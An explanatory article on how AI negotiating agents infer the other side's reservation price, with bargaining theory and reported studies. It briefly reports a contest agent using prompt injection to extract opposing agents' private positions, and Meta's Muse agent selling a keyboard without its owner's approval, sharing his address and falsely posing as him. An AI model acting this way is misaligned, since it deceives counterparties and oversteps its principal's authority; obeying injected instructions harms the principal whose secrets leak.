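# AI negotiating agents and counterparties who do not know their bargaining position is exposed

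## What is an exposed bargaining position?

In a negotiation over price, each side has a limit, the most it would pay or the least it would take, that it normally keeps to itself. A bargaining position is exposed when the other side knows that limit or can estimate it well. People have always tried to work out each other's limits, and good salespeople do it for a living. AI agents, meaning AI systems that act for someone over several steps (here by searching, making offers and closing deals), now negotiate with suppliers, shoppers and private sellers. They can estimate limits in thousands of conversations at once, and the people they negotiate with may not know they are doing it.

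Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle and would accept $200 for it. A man who would pay up to $300 has his AI agent write to her. She asks whether he could collect it before Friday and later mentions that her hallway has to be empty by then. She answers every message within a minute and never mentions another interested buyer. The agent infers that she is moving on Friday and has no other bidder, estimates that she would take about $200, and offers $205. She accepts. If neither side had known anything about the other, they might have settled near $250.

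The man is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The woman is the counterparty. Her $200 and his $300 are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Economists also call a buyer's reservation price the buyer's willingness to pay. Each reservation price depends on the party's outside option, which is what they get if the deal falls through. Hers is to squeeze the bicycle into the van and keep it, which is worth about $200 to her after allowing for the trouble. If a neighbour were offering $260, her outside option and her reservation price would both be $260. The agent therefore learns a lot about her reservation price from knowing that she has no other bidder.

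The gap between the two reservation prices is the surplus, here $100, and the price divides it. At $250 each side gains $50. At $205 she gains $5 and he gains $95, so compared with an even split, the agent's inference was worth $45 to him and cost her the same amount. The even split is only a baseline for measuring the inference's effect. She isn't entitled to it, and two strangers could easily have ended at $230 or $270.

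Her deadline also weakens her directly. In the standard model of haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks what a deal is worth to them. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with a short version of this model, whose rules show how much patience can matter. Two players divide 100 points over at most three rounds. The first player makes the offers in rounds one and three, and the second player makes the offer in round two. If the last offer fails, both get nothing. Each round of delay cuts the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%.

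The theoretical prediction comes from working backwards. In round three, the second player should accept almost anything, so the first player can expect about 100 points. In round two, the prospect of those 100 points is worth 60 to the first player, so the second player has to offer 60 and keeps 40. In round one, the prospect of those 40 points is worth 16 to the second player, so the first player offers 16 and keeps 84. Swapping only the two discount rates raises the second player's share from 16 to 36.

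Real people do not follow this arithmetic closely, and earlier experiments that Fu and colleagues review suggest that a sense of fairness is why. The calculation also assumes that both players know both discount rates, but in the bicycle sale only one side does. The agent can tell that the woman is in a hurry, while she cannot tell whether the man needs a bicycle tomorrow or next spring.

### Three conditions

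In this sale, her position is exposed, she does not know it, and the agent uses it. Changing one of these facts at a time shows what each contributes.

Suppose she realises that the agent has worked out her situation. She still moves on Friday and has no other bidder, so her position is as weak as before. But she now sees the $205 as an offer based on a guess at her minimum, when she might otherwise have taken it as evidence of what old bicycles sell for. Knowing this lets her answer more slowly, ask for $280, or spend the evening looking for a second bidder.

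If the agent knows everything but ignores it and offers $250, as it would have done in ignorance, the woman selling the bicycle loses no money in this sale through exposure alone. But she cannot verify the agent's restraint, and the knowledge is still available for the next negotiation. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, distinguishes between proving to the other side what information an agent holds and proving what rule it follows in using that information. In Xie's model, where a seller's pricing agent faces a buyer's agent, evidence of a restrained rule can prevent unauthorised extraction, while evidence that the buyer values the goods highly can be used to justify a high price. The bicycle seller would be helped by proof that the agent always offers the midpoint, but not by proof that it had estimated her minimum correctly.

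The estimate may also be wrong. If the agent puts her minimum at $150 and makes a final offer of $155, she refuses, and both lose a deal with $100 of surplus. If it puts her minimum at $240 and offers $245, she gets well above her true minimum. Errors can block a sale even when both agents try to be fair, as in Xie's example of two agents that apply the same rule for sharing the surplus to different estimates of value. Suppose the woman's agent estimates that the bicycle is worth $380 to the man and asks for the midpoint, $290. The man's agent uses his actual limit of $300 and will go no higher than its own midpoint, $250. Both agents are splitting the surplus equally by their own figures, but no price satisfies both.

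That last variation gave her an agent too. Her agent need not answer within a minute or mention the hallway, and it might estimate his $300 while his agent estimates her $200. The result then depends partly on which agent is better. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes research on retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match. An agent can also fail its own principal. In another example from that research, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on a phone and the agent bought it for $900.

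Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, bargain with each other 9,840 times over supply contracts. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did. They also cite Anthropic's Project Deal, in which stronger agents got better prices for employees' belongings. But in their own results, which company made the model was a more reliable predictor of who captured the surplus than the model's capability, and the patience written into an agent's instructions mattered more than either. A woman who has to be out by Friday could therefore tell her agent to haggle over the bicycle as if she had all month. But both sides in the experiment knew the patience settings, so it did not test whether such a bluff would work.

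### How the information arrives

If the woman writes that she would take $200, she has volunteered her reservation price. But a disclosure can be less voluntary than it looks. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a contest, led by researchers at MIT, in which AI agents from more than 40 countries held over 180,000 negotiations. One successful agent, nicknamed "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport first and then claim value using whatever it had learned by listening. The other side chooses to share that information, but without intending it to be used this way.

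In the actual bicycle case she never mentions a minimum price, and the agent infers it. An agent can also make inferences from behaviour alone. A shopper who returns to the same sofa three times shows interest in it without writing anything. Nibble, a chatbot that haggles with online shoppers, can open a negotiation when a visitor lingers on a page, comes back to it or moves to leave, according to its description on the e-commerce platform BigCommerce. The description presents this as a way to capture "high-intent but uncommitted customers".

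Information can also reach the other side by mistake, as when a seller writes "I'd let it go for 200" to her sister but sends it to the buyer. Or it can be stolen, if the buyer's agent gets into her email account. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which one side hides an instruction in its message and the other side's AI system obeys it. This is closer to theft than to listening, even though it involves no break-in. PYMNTS reports that one high-scoring contestant, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions.

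The difficult cases lie between volunteering and inference, because one message can volunteer a fact and let the reader infer another. The woman told the buyer about Friday because he needed to know when to come, but she did not choose to reveal that she would take $200 and may not have realized that he could infer it.

Extraction and exploitation are easy to confuse. Extraction, as used here, means using what one knows to take a larger share of the surplus. The agent extracted $45 beyond the midpoint, and someone can accept that description and still think the deal was fair. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of somebody, so anyone who calls the $205 offer exploitation has to argue why using this knowledge in this way was unfair.

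Silence also differs from lying. The agent in the bicycle case said nothing untrue; it made an offer and kept its reasons to itself, as buyers generally do. It would have lied if it had written that its principal could not go above $210, or that he was about to see a similar bicycle for $190. Some messages fall between silence and lying. "Since you're probably busy this week, I could take it off your hands tonight" contains no false statement, but it uses the deadline to apply pressure while appearing considerate.

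### Where AI agents negotiate in late 2026

Some of the largest buyers use AI agents to negotiate with their suppliers. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart had deployed software from Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. PYMNTS names Maersk and Vodafone among the other firms whose AI negotiators make binding deals. In *Capture savings your team could never reach*, Pactum counts more than 50,000 supplier negotiations for over 50 enterprises, including more than 2,500 at the industrial group Honeywell that covered nearly $500 million of spending.

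The buyer sets the agent's limits before a campaign starts. In one of Pactum's illustrations, the agent asks a supplier for a 2% discount, the supplier offers 1.5%, and the agent agrees because 1.5% is within the buyer's range. The supplier learns that 1.5% was enough, but not whether 1% would have been. The buyer has more information. It uploads each supplier's current terms and spending history and sees an estimate of the savings before any negotiation begins, and the agent then bases its proposals on each supplier's circumstances. Even when the price stays the same, paying suppliers ten days later on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million for the buyer, by Pactum's figures, while the suppliers wait longer for their money.

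Pactum says 82% of Walmart's suppliers preferred its software to a human negotiator. A June interview promoting the company in Procurement Magazine (2026) gave 80% and added that the suppliers considered the outcome fair. An older report, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, gave roughly 75%, along with average savings of 3% for Walmart. Quick answers are a good reason to prefer a machine, particularly for small suppliers with whom nobody negotiated before. But the figures are weak evidence about how the surplus is divided, because a supplier that cannot see the buyer's range has little to judge fairness by. These suppliers know that they are dealing with AI, but they may not know how much it can estimate about them.

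Retail haggling is a smaller business. In early 2026, Shopify's *Nibble* listing advertised the chatbot to online shops for $499 a month, saying it would balance the deal a customer "needs" against the discounts the shop is willing to give. GetApp's *Nibble* entry, updated in March, describes it as selling to businesses as well as consumers, and Fu and colleagues list the fashion retailer ASOS among its users. Here the shop can be the exposed party, because its lowest price is hard to keep secret from customers who pool their results. In 2024, shoppers who found they could not trick Nibble went on social media to compare who had got the best discount (Fortune, 2024).

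On second-hand platforms, the setting closest to the bicycle example, the agents work for private individuals. Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods, has a bargaining agent for sellers. *FishBargain* (Kong et al., 2025) argues for the agent on the grounds that individual sellers are often away when a buyer writes and that many of them negotiate badly. Fu et al. (2026) and Liang and Xu (2026) cite it as a working example, but neither paper gives figures for its use.

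In March, Meta also added suggested prices and AI replies to buyers' questions to Facebook Marketplace, where people in the US and Canada post more than 3.5 million listings a day (Meta, 2026). In September it launched Muse, a personal agent that can negotiate for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives "selling a car for more, lowering a bill" as examples of what the agent achieves.

Within days of its launch, Muse struck a deal to sell a Toronto man's keyboard without the knowledge of its owner, Matt Robb. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb had put Muse in charge of the listing as an experiment. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and falsely wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived. The buyer waited about twenty minutes, then gave up on the deal and left. He told the Guardian that he had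 believed throughout that he was writing to Robb. According to 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), which is based on the Guardian's report, Robb also complained that Muse had accepted low offers without asking him. The case shows that a person can bargain with an AI agent on a popular platform without noticing, and that a seller's own agent can give away his information, although neither party learned the other's reservation price.

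Consumer shopping agents mostly buy at posted prices, and the dispute so far is over whether shops will let them in. Amazon has tried to keep out other companies' agents, while Walmart has chosen to admit them (Sunil, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, 2026). Walmart scheduled its Agent Profiles to launch in November, letting customers either cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200 or approve each order (PYMNTS, *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*, 2026). Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and is discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

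These rules protect customers from runaway agents and retailers from impostors, but they also give retailers information about buyers. The retailer runs the system that holds the buyer's spending cap, so it has information about the buyer's limits, although the cap is not a reservation price for any particular item. An agent that has to name its principal also gives the retailer the identity it needs to set a personalised price, which is a price for one buyer based on data about that buyer.

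## How do AI agents learn what the other side would accept?

The agent buying the bicycle had little information: a deadline, quick replies and no mention of another bidder. Many agents have more, and some are explicitly told the other side's limit.

### Stated limits and hints

AI agents often give away their clients' limits without much pressure. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download) negotiated refunds, bills and sales for simulated clients. Each model played 1,435 scenarios and stated the client's reservation price, the worst price the client would accept, in 2% to 80% of them, depending on the model. In one billing dispute, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165, then added that the customer would file a formal complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider's side, which followed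 a script, settled at $145.

The models sometimes stated the limit even when the counterparty was simply cooperative and did not probe for it. Probing for the limit or for some other private fact raised the rate by only about one percentage point. Liu did not test the strongest commercial models and ran most of the 17 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the best current agents may reveal the limit less often.

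To estimate the other side's limit from a stated one, a negotiator only has to decide whether to believe it. Liu's scripted counterparty always believed it, but a person might not, since people also say "$145 is the lowest we can go" when they would take $120. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where AI agents traded employees' belongings, one agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. The seller's agent asked for around $75, and they settled on $65.

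AI agents hint at private information more often than they state it outright, at least in some tests. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of privacy in negotiations among several AI agents, found that one model disclosed 11.0% of its private information in full and another 48.8% partially or through hints. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) call signals that a principal is rushed, motivated or flexible "posture". In their used-car example, the buyer offers $11,500 in cash and the seller's agent replies that the seller is "pretty motivated and just wants this done". The agent names no price in that remark, but it gives the buyer reason to think she would accept less. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that in procurement, a message that reveals low stock or a deadline can have the same effect.

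Counterparties can also trick an agent into revealing information it should keep private. Anthropic raises this risk for markets less friendly than the one in its own office.

### The sequence of offers

An agent's offers can reveal its limit even if the agent never mentions it. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose agent has a budget of $3,000 for health insurance. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases are $250 and $100, so the second is 40% of the first. If every later increase were also 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017. The insurer can use this calculation to estimate the budget from the offers alone.

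A more careful insurer would treat each step as evidence and update its estimate by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts by thinking Alice's budget is equally likely to be $3,000 or $3,500, for an average of $3,250. In its past negotiations, buyers with $3,000 budgets made a small third-round increase like hers 80% of the time, while buyers with $3,500 budgets, who had more room, did so 20% of the time. Among 50 buyers with each budget, 40 of the $3,000 buyers and 10 of the $3,500 buyers would make the small increase. Alice has just made one, so the chance that her budget is $3,000 is now 40 in 50, or 80%, and the average estimate drops to $3,100. If a second small increase were equally strong evidence, the chance would rise to about 94%.

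The inference depends on the two kinds of buyer behaving differently. If buyers with $3,500 made small increases just as often, the insurer would learn nothing from Alice's, and the odds would stay even. Game theorists call this pooling. In the theoretical benchmark that Liang and Xu used for some of their supply-contract negotiations, one type of buyer accepts the seller's opening offer and the other rejects it and makes a counteroffer, so the seller can identify the buyer's type from a single refusal.

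Rani's term for the general problem is behavioural privacy leakage: a counterparty infers a private limit from the way an agent negotiates, even though the agent never discloses it. The clues include the timing of replies, the shape of the path the offers follow, the size of each concession and how soon the offers settle. Rani also defines what it would mean for offers to protect a budget. Take any two similar budgets, θ and θ′, and any set S of possible offer sequences. The agent's negotiating method M has to satisfy

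Pr[M(θ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(θ′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. In words, an agent with one budget should be almost as likely to make a given series of offers as an agent with the other. This is differential privacy, a standard from the protection of databases, applied to bargaining. If δ is zero, no series of offers can multiply the counterparty's odds between the two budgets by more than e^ε. Alice's small increase multiplied them by four, so for that step alone ε would have to be at least 1.4. An agent that follows a fixed formula offers no protection of this kind, because each budget produces its own sequence. Rani's remedy is to randomise the offers.

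To see how much a counterparty could learn, Rani trained three standard prediction programs on simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. They estimated the budget to within about $300 in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the average budget would have come that close in about 10%. But the simulated buyers' offers followed a formula, rising steadily towards the budget and reaching it in the last round, so a program that had learned the formula could roughly calculate the budget. The accuracy reflects how predictable that formula is, and real agents' budgets may be much harder to estimate.

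### The time taken to answer

There is evidence from real people that response delays can reveal what a seller would accept. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) analysed 1.02 million bargaining exchanges on eBay from 2012 and 2013. As offers rose from 20% of the list price to the full price, the median time sellers took to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours. As offers rose from zero to 70%, the median time to reject rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. This is because close decisions take longer. A seller who would take $60 can reject $20 at once but has to think about $55.

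Cotet and colleagues then posed as buyers and made 3,586 offers on trading cards, varying the amounts to test whether offer size caused the differences in response time. Sellers again accepted higher offers faster. They also again took longer to reject higher offers, but this result was too uncertain to confirm the effect.

A slow rejection is the useful signal, because an acceptance ends the bargaining. In the eBay records, sellers who had taken longer to reject a first offer were more likely to accept a second one, after controlling for the size of the second offer. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023), an earlier laboratory experiment, found the same pattern in buyers, who took longer to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) provides a general theory of which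 hidden quantities, such as willingness to pay, response times can reveal.

Yet eBay buyers mostly failed to use the signal. They were less likely to make a second offer to a slow seller, although slow sellers were the better prospects. Software that records the time of every message could avoid that mistake, but it would still need to account for what the person was answering. The bicycle seller's quick replies about collection times suggested that she was eager, but an equally quick refusal of $180 would have suggested that the offer was far too low. The signal is also weak. A seller may be slow for unrelated reasons, such as being asleep, and the effect of offer size on rejection times was less than half as strong as on acceptance times.

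### What a shopper's questions reveal

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether an AI agent's shopping reveals what its principal would pay, even when the agent was never given a figure. One AI agent shopped and another sold, for up to four exchanges, in a simulated shop with five pairs of headphones priced from $49.99 to $399.99. The seller was told not to ask about budget unless the buyer brought it up. A separate AI agent with no price list then read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

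In half of the trials, the shopping agent received a description of a customer but no budget figure. The six descriptions ranged from a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" to an audiophile who had spent thousands on equipment. Alavi and Nozari assigned each description a target willingness to pay of $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. In the other half, the agent received no description, only one of these amounts as the customer's maximum budget and an instruction to keep it strictly confidential. Each of the 12 set-ups ran 60 times, for a total of 720 conversations.

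The main result is the slope of the estimates, or how much the estimate changes with the target. With a slope of 1, a customer who would pay $100 more gets an estimate $100 higher. The slope was 1.00 for descriptions and 0.21 for secret budgets. When the secret budget rose tenfold, the average estimate only doubled.

Alavi and Nozari tested two explanations that would make the slope of 1.00 less interesting. The estimating agent might just have picked up on words about money that the shopping agent repeated from its instructions, so they rewrote the descriptions without any financial vocabulary. The slope fell to 0.85. The estimating agent might also have recognised a student and assumed that students are poor, so they had another AI agent delete references to occupation, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the original transcripts, leaving the product questions and reactions to prices.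 The slope was still 0.93.

| Target | Estimate from description | Same, identity cues deleted from transcript | Description without money words | Secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
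| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

These are averages, and individual estimates can be inaccurate even when the slope is near 1. With the original descriptions, 58% of the estimates fell within 25% of the target, and the average error was $48. The estimates also relied on prices mentioned in the conversation. Without those prices, the estimating agent still ranked the six customers correctly, but its estimate for the audiophile was $1,390.

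Alavi and Nozari call the mechanism role coherence. An agent that receives a description of a customer shops as that customer would. For the student, it asks whether better noise cancelling is worth another $40. For the audiophile, it asks about lossless codecs and doesn't object to a price of $399.99. Each question helps the customer but is also a clue to the budget, much like Alice's small increase. An agent that has only a secret number has no role to play, so it asks general questions about features and warranties whatever the number is.

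Alavi and Nozari therefore argue that instructing the agent to keep secrets cannot stop the leak. Such an instruction forbids the agent from saying something specific, but an agent with only a description has no figure to withhold. The information is spread across all its questions and its reactions to prices, which are the help the customer wanted. They would rather change what the agent receives or what the seller can observe, for example with an anonymising intermediary.

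The argument is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. Alavi and Nozari deleted phrases from finished conversations, and never gave an agent both a description and an instruction to hide what the customer could afford. An agent with that instruction from the start could have asked different questions, for instance about every pair in the shop. The secret-budget agents had a secrecy instruction but also lacked a description, so either difference could explain their low slope. The deletions were also incomplete, and some of the edited opening lines still include "reasonably priced" or "nothing too fancy".

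The larger problem is that the experiment had no real customers. Alavi and Nozari wrote descriptions to suggest particular price levels, then used those levels as the targets. The experiment shows that one AI agent can infer the price level in another's instructions from how it shops. A real graduate student might have saved up for a $300 pair. When Alavi and Nozari wrote alternative descriptions for the $300 level, the average estimate was $290 for an investment analyst and $480 for an audio engineer. No purchase could have shown that the audiophile would pay $500, since the most expensive pair cost $399.99. The estimate of $510 is probably based partly on a general idea of what audiophiles spend, which the researchers and the model share.

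All the agents were also copies of one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Alavi and Nozari expect other models trained on dialogue to behave similarly, but they argue this from theory and did not test another model.

Other research supports the weaker claim that secrecy instructions help less than one would hope. In *MAGPIE*, instructions to protect private information lowered leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and Shi found that instructions and training could make agents leak less, but the agents then refused more of their principals' legitimate requests.

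### People's own words

There is little evidence on how well AI can estimate a person's limit from their writing or voice, such as the messages the bicycle seller wrote herself. A proper test would establish what real people would accept, have an AI agent bargain with them, and compare the agent's estimates with their actual limits. None of the experiments described here did that. Liu, Rani, and Alavi and Nozari all used simulated principals. Cotet and colleagues studied real people but excluded every exchange that included a written message, about a tenth of the total.

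The closest evidence on what agents learn through conversation comes from AI agents bargaining with each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. Agents given no information about the other side still identified its priorities better than chance as the conversation went on. But an agent can know that a buyer cares about delivery without knowing the most she would pay.

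Voice matters because AI agents already make phone calls. Li and Shi mention Pine AI, which employs Li and negotiates bills by phone, and a Google service that calls small businesses to ask about prices. Human negotiators listen for hesitation or relief in the other person's voice. How much an AI agent can learn about a reservation price from these cues remains largely unmeasured.

People are not necessarily hard for an agent to read. "My hallway has to be empty by Friday" reveals the same deadline whether a person or an agent writes it. But there is no measure of how accurately agents use such clues to estimate what a person would accept.

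### Records from before the conversation

A seller can also start by estimating the most a buyer would pay, by comparing her browsing and past purchases with those of earlier customers. Suppose that among past visitors who looked at a sofa three times, 80% bought it when it cost $800, 50% when it cost $900 and 20% when it cost $1,000. About half of these visitors would pay $900 or more, so the shop can estimate that a new three-time visitor would pay up to roughly $900. This is an estimate for a group, and the new visitor may have only $600. More data lets the shop compare her with a narrower group. Alavi and Nozari cite a 2020 article by the economist Benjamin Shiller, which found browsing histories alone highly effective for approximating the most a buyer would pay.

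A negotiating agent gets its starting odds from the records and updates them based on the conversation. Alice's insurer began at fifty-fifty. If it had known what she paid in each of the last three years, it might have begun much closer to $3,000 and needed fewer offers to get there. Pactum's buyers start with similar information when they upload a supplier's terms and spending history.

### One provider on both sides

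If the same company serves both sides, it may already know what each would accept. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and at what prices. Their answers went into the instructions of separate Claude agents, which then bargained with each other. Anthropic does not report any agent seeing another's instructions, but Anthropic had both sides' prices before the bargaining began.

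Commercial platforms could end up in the same position. Meta, for example, runs both the Muse agent and the price suggestions on Facebook Marketplace. If a buyer told Muse her maximum and the seller used Meta's suggested price, only Meta's internal rules would determine whether her maximum could influence that price.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that an assistant advising buyers should not also act as a merchant's sales agent, and that merchants should use a separate agent that discloses its commercial role. That would reduce the conflict of interest in the advice. But the merchant could still learn the most the buyer would pay unless the provider also kept the two agents' data apart, and neither the buyer nor the merchant could check that from the conversation.

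## What is the information worth, and who loses?

The value of knowing someone's limit is easiest to calculate when nobody haggles. Suppose a seller posts a price for an item that costs nothing to supply, and each buyer takes it or leaves it. Each buyer's limit, the most they would pay, is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. A seller who knows only this does best by charging $50. Half of the buyers accept, so the seller earns $25 per buyer, averaged over all buyers. Those who accept have an average limit of $75, so they gain $25 each on average, or $12.50 averaged over all buyers.

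Now suppose the seller can see each buyer's value. It charges $80 to a buyer who would pay $80 and $20 to one who would pay $20. Everyone buys, the seller earns an average of $50 per buyer, and the buyers gain nothing.

Exposure has raised the total surplus from $37.50 to $50, because people who value the item at less than $50 used to go without it. But no buyer is better off, and buyers as a group have lost their share, which was a third of the original surplus. The buyer who values the item at $80 used to gain $30 and now gains nothing. The buyer who values it at $20 now gets it but pays the full $20, so she gains nothing either.

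### Rough estimates

Agents' estimates are usually less exact than this. Suppose the seller can tell only whether a buyer's value is above or below $50. It charges $50 to the upper group, who all buy, and $25 to the lower group, half of whom buy. Both sides do better than under the single price. If the seller can tell which quarter of the range a buyer is in, it charges $12.50, $25, $50 or $75, and buyers as a group are worse off than when the seller knew nothing.

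| What the seller knows | Seller earns per buyer | Buyers gain on average | Surplus lost to missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall range | $25.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Which half of the range | $31.25 | $15.63 | $3.13 |
| Which quarter | $39.06 | $10.16 | $0.78 |
| The exact value | $50.00 | $0 | $0 |

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every way that buyers and the seller could share the gains in a market like this when the seller has partial information. Buyers cannot get less than $0, because they can refuse to buy. The seller cannot get less than $25, because it can ignore the information and charge $50. Together they cannot get more than $50. On a graph, these three limits form a triangle. At its corners, buyers get $0 and the seller $25, buyers get $0 and the seller $50, or each side gets $25. Bergemann and colleagues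 proved that every point in the triangle is possible, given the right way of sorting buyers into groups. The fact that a seller has data on its buyers therefore does not determine who gains from it.

The corner where buyers get $25 is the surprising one because the seller has more information and earns nothing extra from it. A smaller market shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 people would pay $100 for a chair and 40 would pay $50. The seller makes $6,000 by charging $100 and $5,000 by charging $50, so it charges $100 and no buyer gains anything. Now suppose somebody sorts the buyers into two groups for the seller. The first group has all 40 of the $50 buyers and 40 of the $100 buyers. The seller makes $4,000 from this group at either price, so it may as well charge $50. The second group has the other 20 buyers, who pay $100 each. The seller still makes $6,000, but all 100 people get a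 chair and 40 of the $100 buyers save $50 each.

The seller could also charge the first group $100 without losing anything, and then the buyers would gain nothing. Bergemann and colleagues showed that in general the same sorting can produce the best or the worst result for buyers, depending on which of several equally profitable prices the seller picks. Kuwahara's *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) corrects a technical claim in their paper about replacing random prices with fixed ones, but the proof of the triangle does not depend on that claim.

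Somebody also has to want the buyers to benefit. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that gives sellers its data for free, in whatever form helps consumers most, perhaps under pressure from a regulator. A company that sold the data would want to sell as much as possible. An agent that works for the seller and estimates each buyer's limit as closely as it can moves towards the corner where the seller gets all $50.

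### When both limits are private

In ordinary haggling, neither side knows the other's limit. This protects both of them but also makes them miss some deals. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no deal.

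Suppose the man and the woman with the bicycle use this procedure, and each knows only that the other's reservation price is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $400. He would pay up to $300, but if he writes $300, he overpays whenever she would have taken less. So he writes a lower price, and for the same reason she writes a price above her minimum. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, in which she asks for two thirds of her reservation price plus $100 and he offers two thirds of his plus about $33. If her reservation price is $200 and his is $300, both write $233 and the sale just goes through. If he would pay only $290, he writes $227 and the sale fails, although he would have paid $90 more than her minimum.

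With these strategies, the two trade only if his limit exceeds hers by at least $100, a quarter of the range. This blocks 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides, but those deals offer the smallest gains, so the loss is only 16% of the possible surplus.

A better procedure would not solve the problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no bargaining rules can produce a deal every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The proof assumes that each side knows only its own limit, that the ranges of possible limits overlap without gaps, that nobody takes part at an expected loss, and that no outsider puts in money. Each side gains by misstating its limit a little, so the rules would have to pay both to be honest, and those payments add up to more than the deals are worth. For the bicycle, an outsider would have to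 contribute at least $67 per negotiation, which equals the average surplus from all worthwhile deals. The paper also shows that in this evenly spread case, no procedure can produce more surplus on average than Chatterjee and Samuelson's does.

Exposing one side's limit removes the obstacle. If the man's agent knows the woman's limit and can make a final offer, it offers slightly more than that limit whenever the bicycle is worth more than that to him, and she accepts, so no worthwhile deal fails. But his expected gain per negotiation rises from about $28 to $67, while hers falls from about $28 to almost nothing. Only about $10 of his additional $39 comes from deals that would have failed if both limits were private, and the rest comes from her.

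That is the most he could gain. In practice she may be able to refuse $205 and wait for a better offer, and a second bidder would protect her even if he knew her exact limit. In theory, exposing both sides' positions should also allow every worthwhile deal, but AI agents do not always behave that way. In the simulated auctions in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 made more aggressive demands when they were given everyone's exact values instead of just their ranking, and their total gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum.

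### What unawareness adds

A buyer who faces a posted price only once gains nothing from knowing how the seller chose it, unless she can hide her value or shop elsewhere. Knowing can help her if she will be back. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) models a shop that sells to the same customers twice and can record what they did the first time. Suppose half the customers value the item at $10 on each visit and half at $6, and the item costs the shop nothing.

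Without tracking, the shop charges everyone $6 and earns $12 per customer over the two visits. If it charged $10, only half would buy, and it would earn an average of $10 per customer over the two visits. At the $6 price, the $10 customers gain $4 on each visit, or $8 in all, and the $6 customers gain nothing.

With tracking, the shop charges $10 on the first visit. On the second visit, it charges $10 again to anyone who bought and $6 to anyone who refused. If the customers don't know about the tracking, the $10 customers pay $20 in total and the $6 customers pay $6 once, so the shop earns an average of $13 per customer. The $10 customers' gain falls from $8 to nothing.

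Customers lose $4 on average from this, and the shop gains only $1. The other $3 disappears because the shop has to turn away its $6 customers on the first visit to find out who they are, so they buy once instead of twice. Exposure therefore reduces the total surplus here, whereas it increased it with the posted price.

Now suppose the customers understand the system. A $10 customer can refuse the first offer, which makes her look like a $6 customer, and then buy at $6 for a gain of $4. To keep her buying on both visits, the shop has to leave her with at least $4, so it can charge her at most $16 in total. Its average earnings then fall to $11, less than the $12 it would earn by not tracking and charging everyone $6. Acquisti and Varian proved that in this basic model, where the shop can commit to its pricing policy in advance, tracking is never profitable when all customers understand it.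 The shop's extra $1 therefore comes entirely from customers who don't understand how the tracking works.

If only some customers understand, tracking is profitable with these numbers only when more than six in seven customers are unaware, so a fairly small group of aware customers can protect everyone. When the unaware share is higher than that, aware customers lose too. An aware $10 customer gains $4 by waiting, but would have gained $8 without tracking. Acquisti and Varian also found that tracking can be profitable even when everyone is aware, if the shop can offer returning customers an extra service that its high-value customers particularly like, such as faster checkout.

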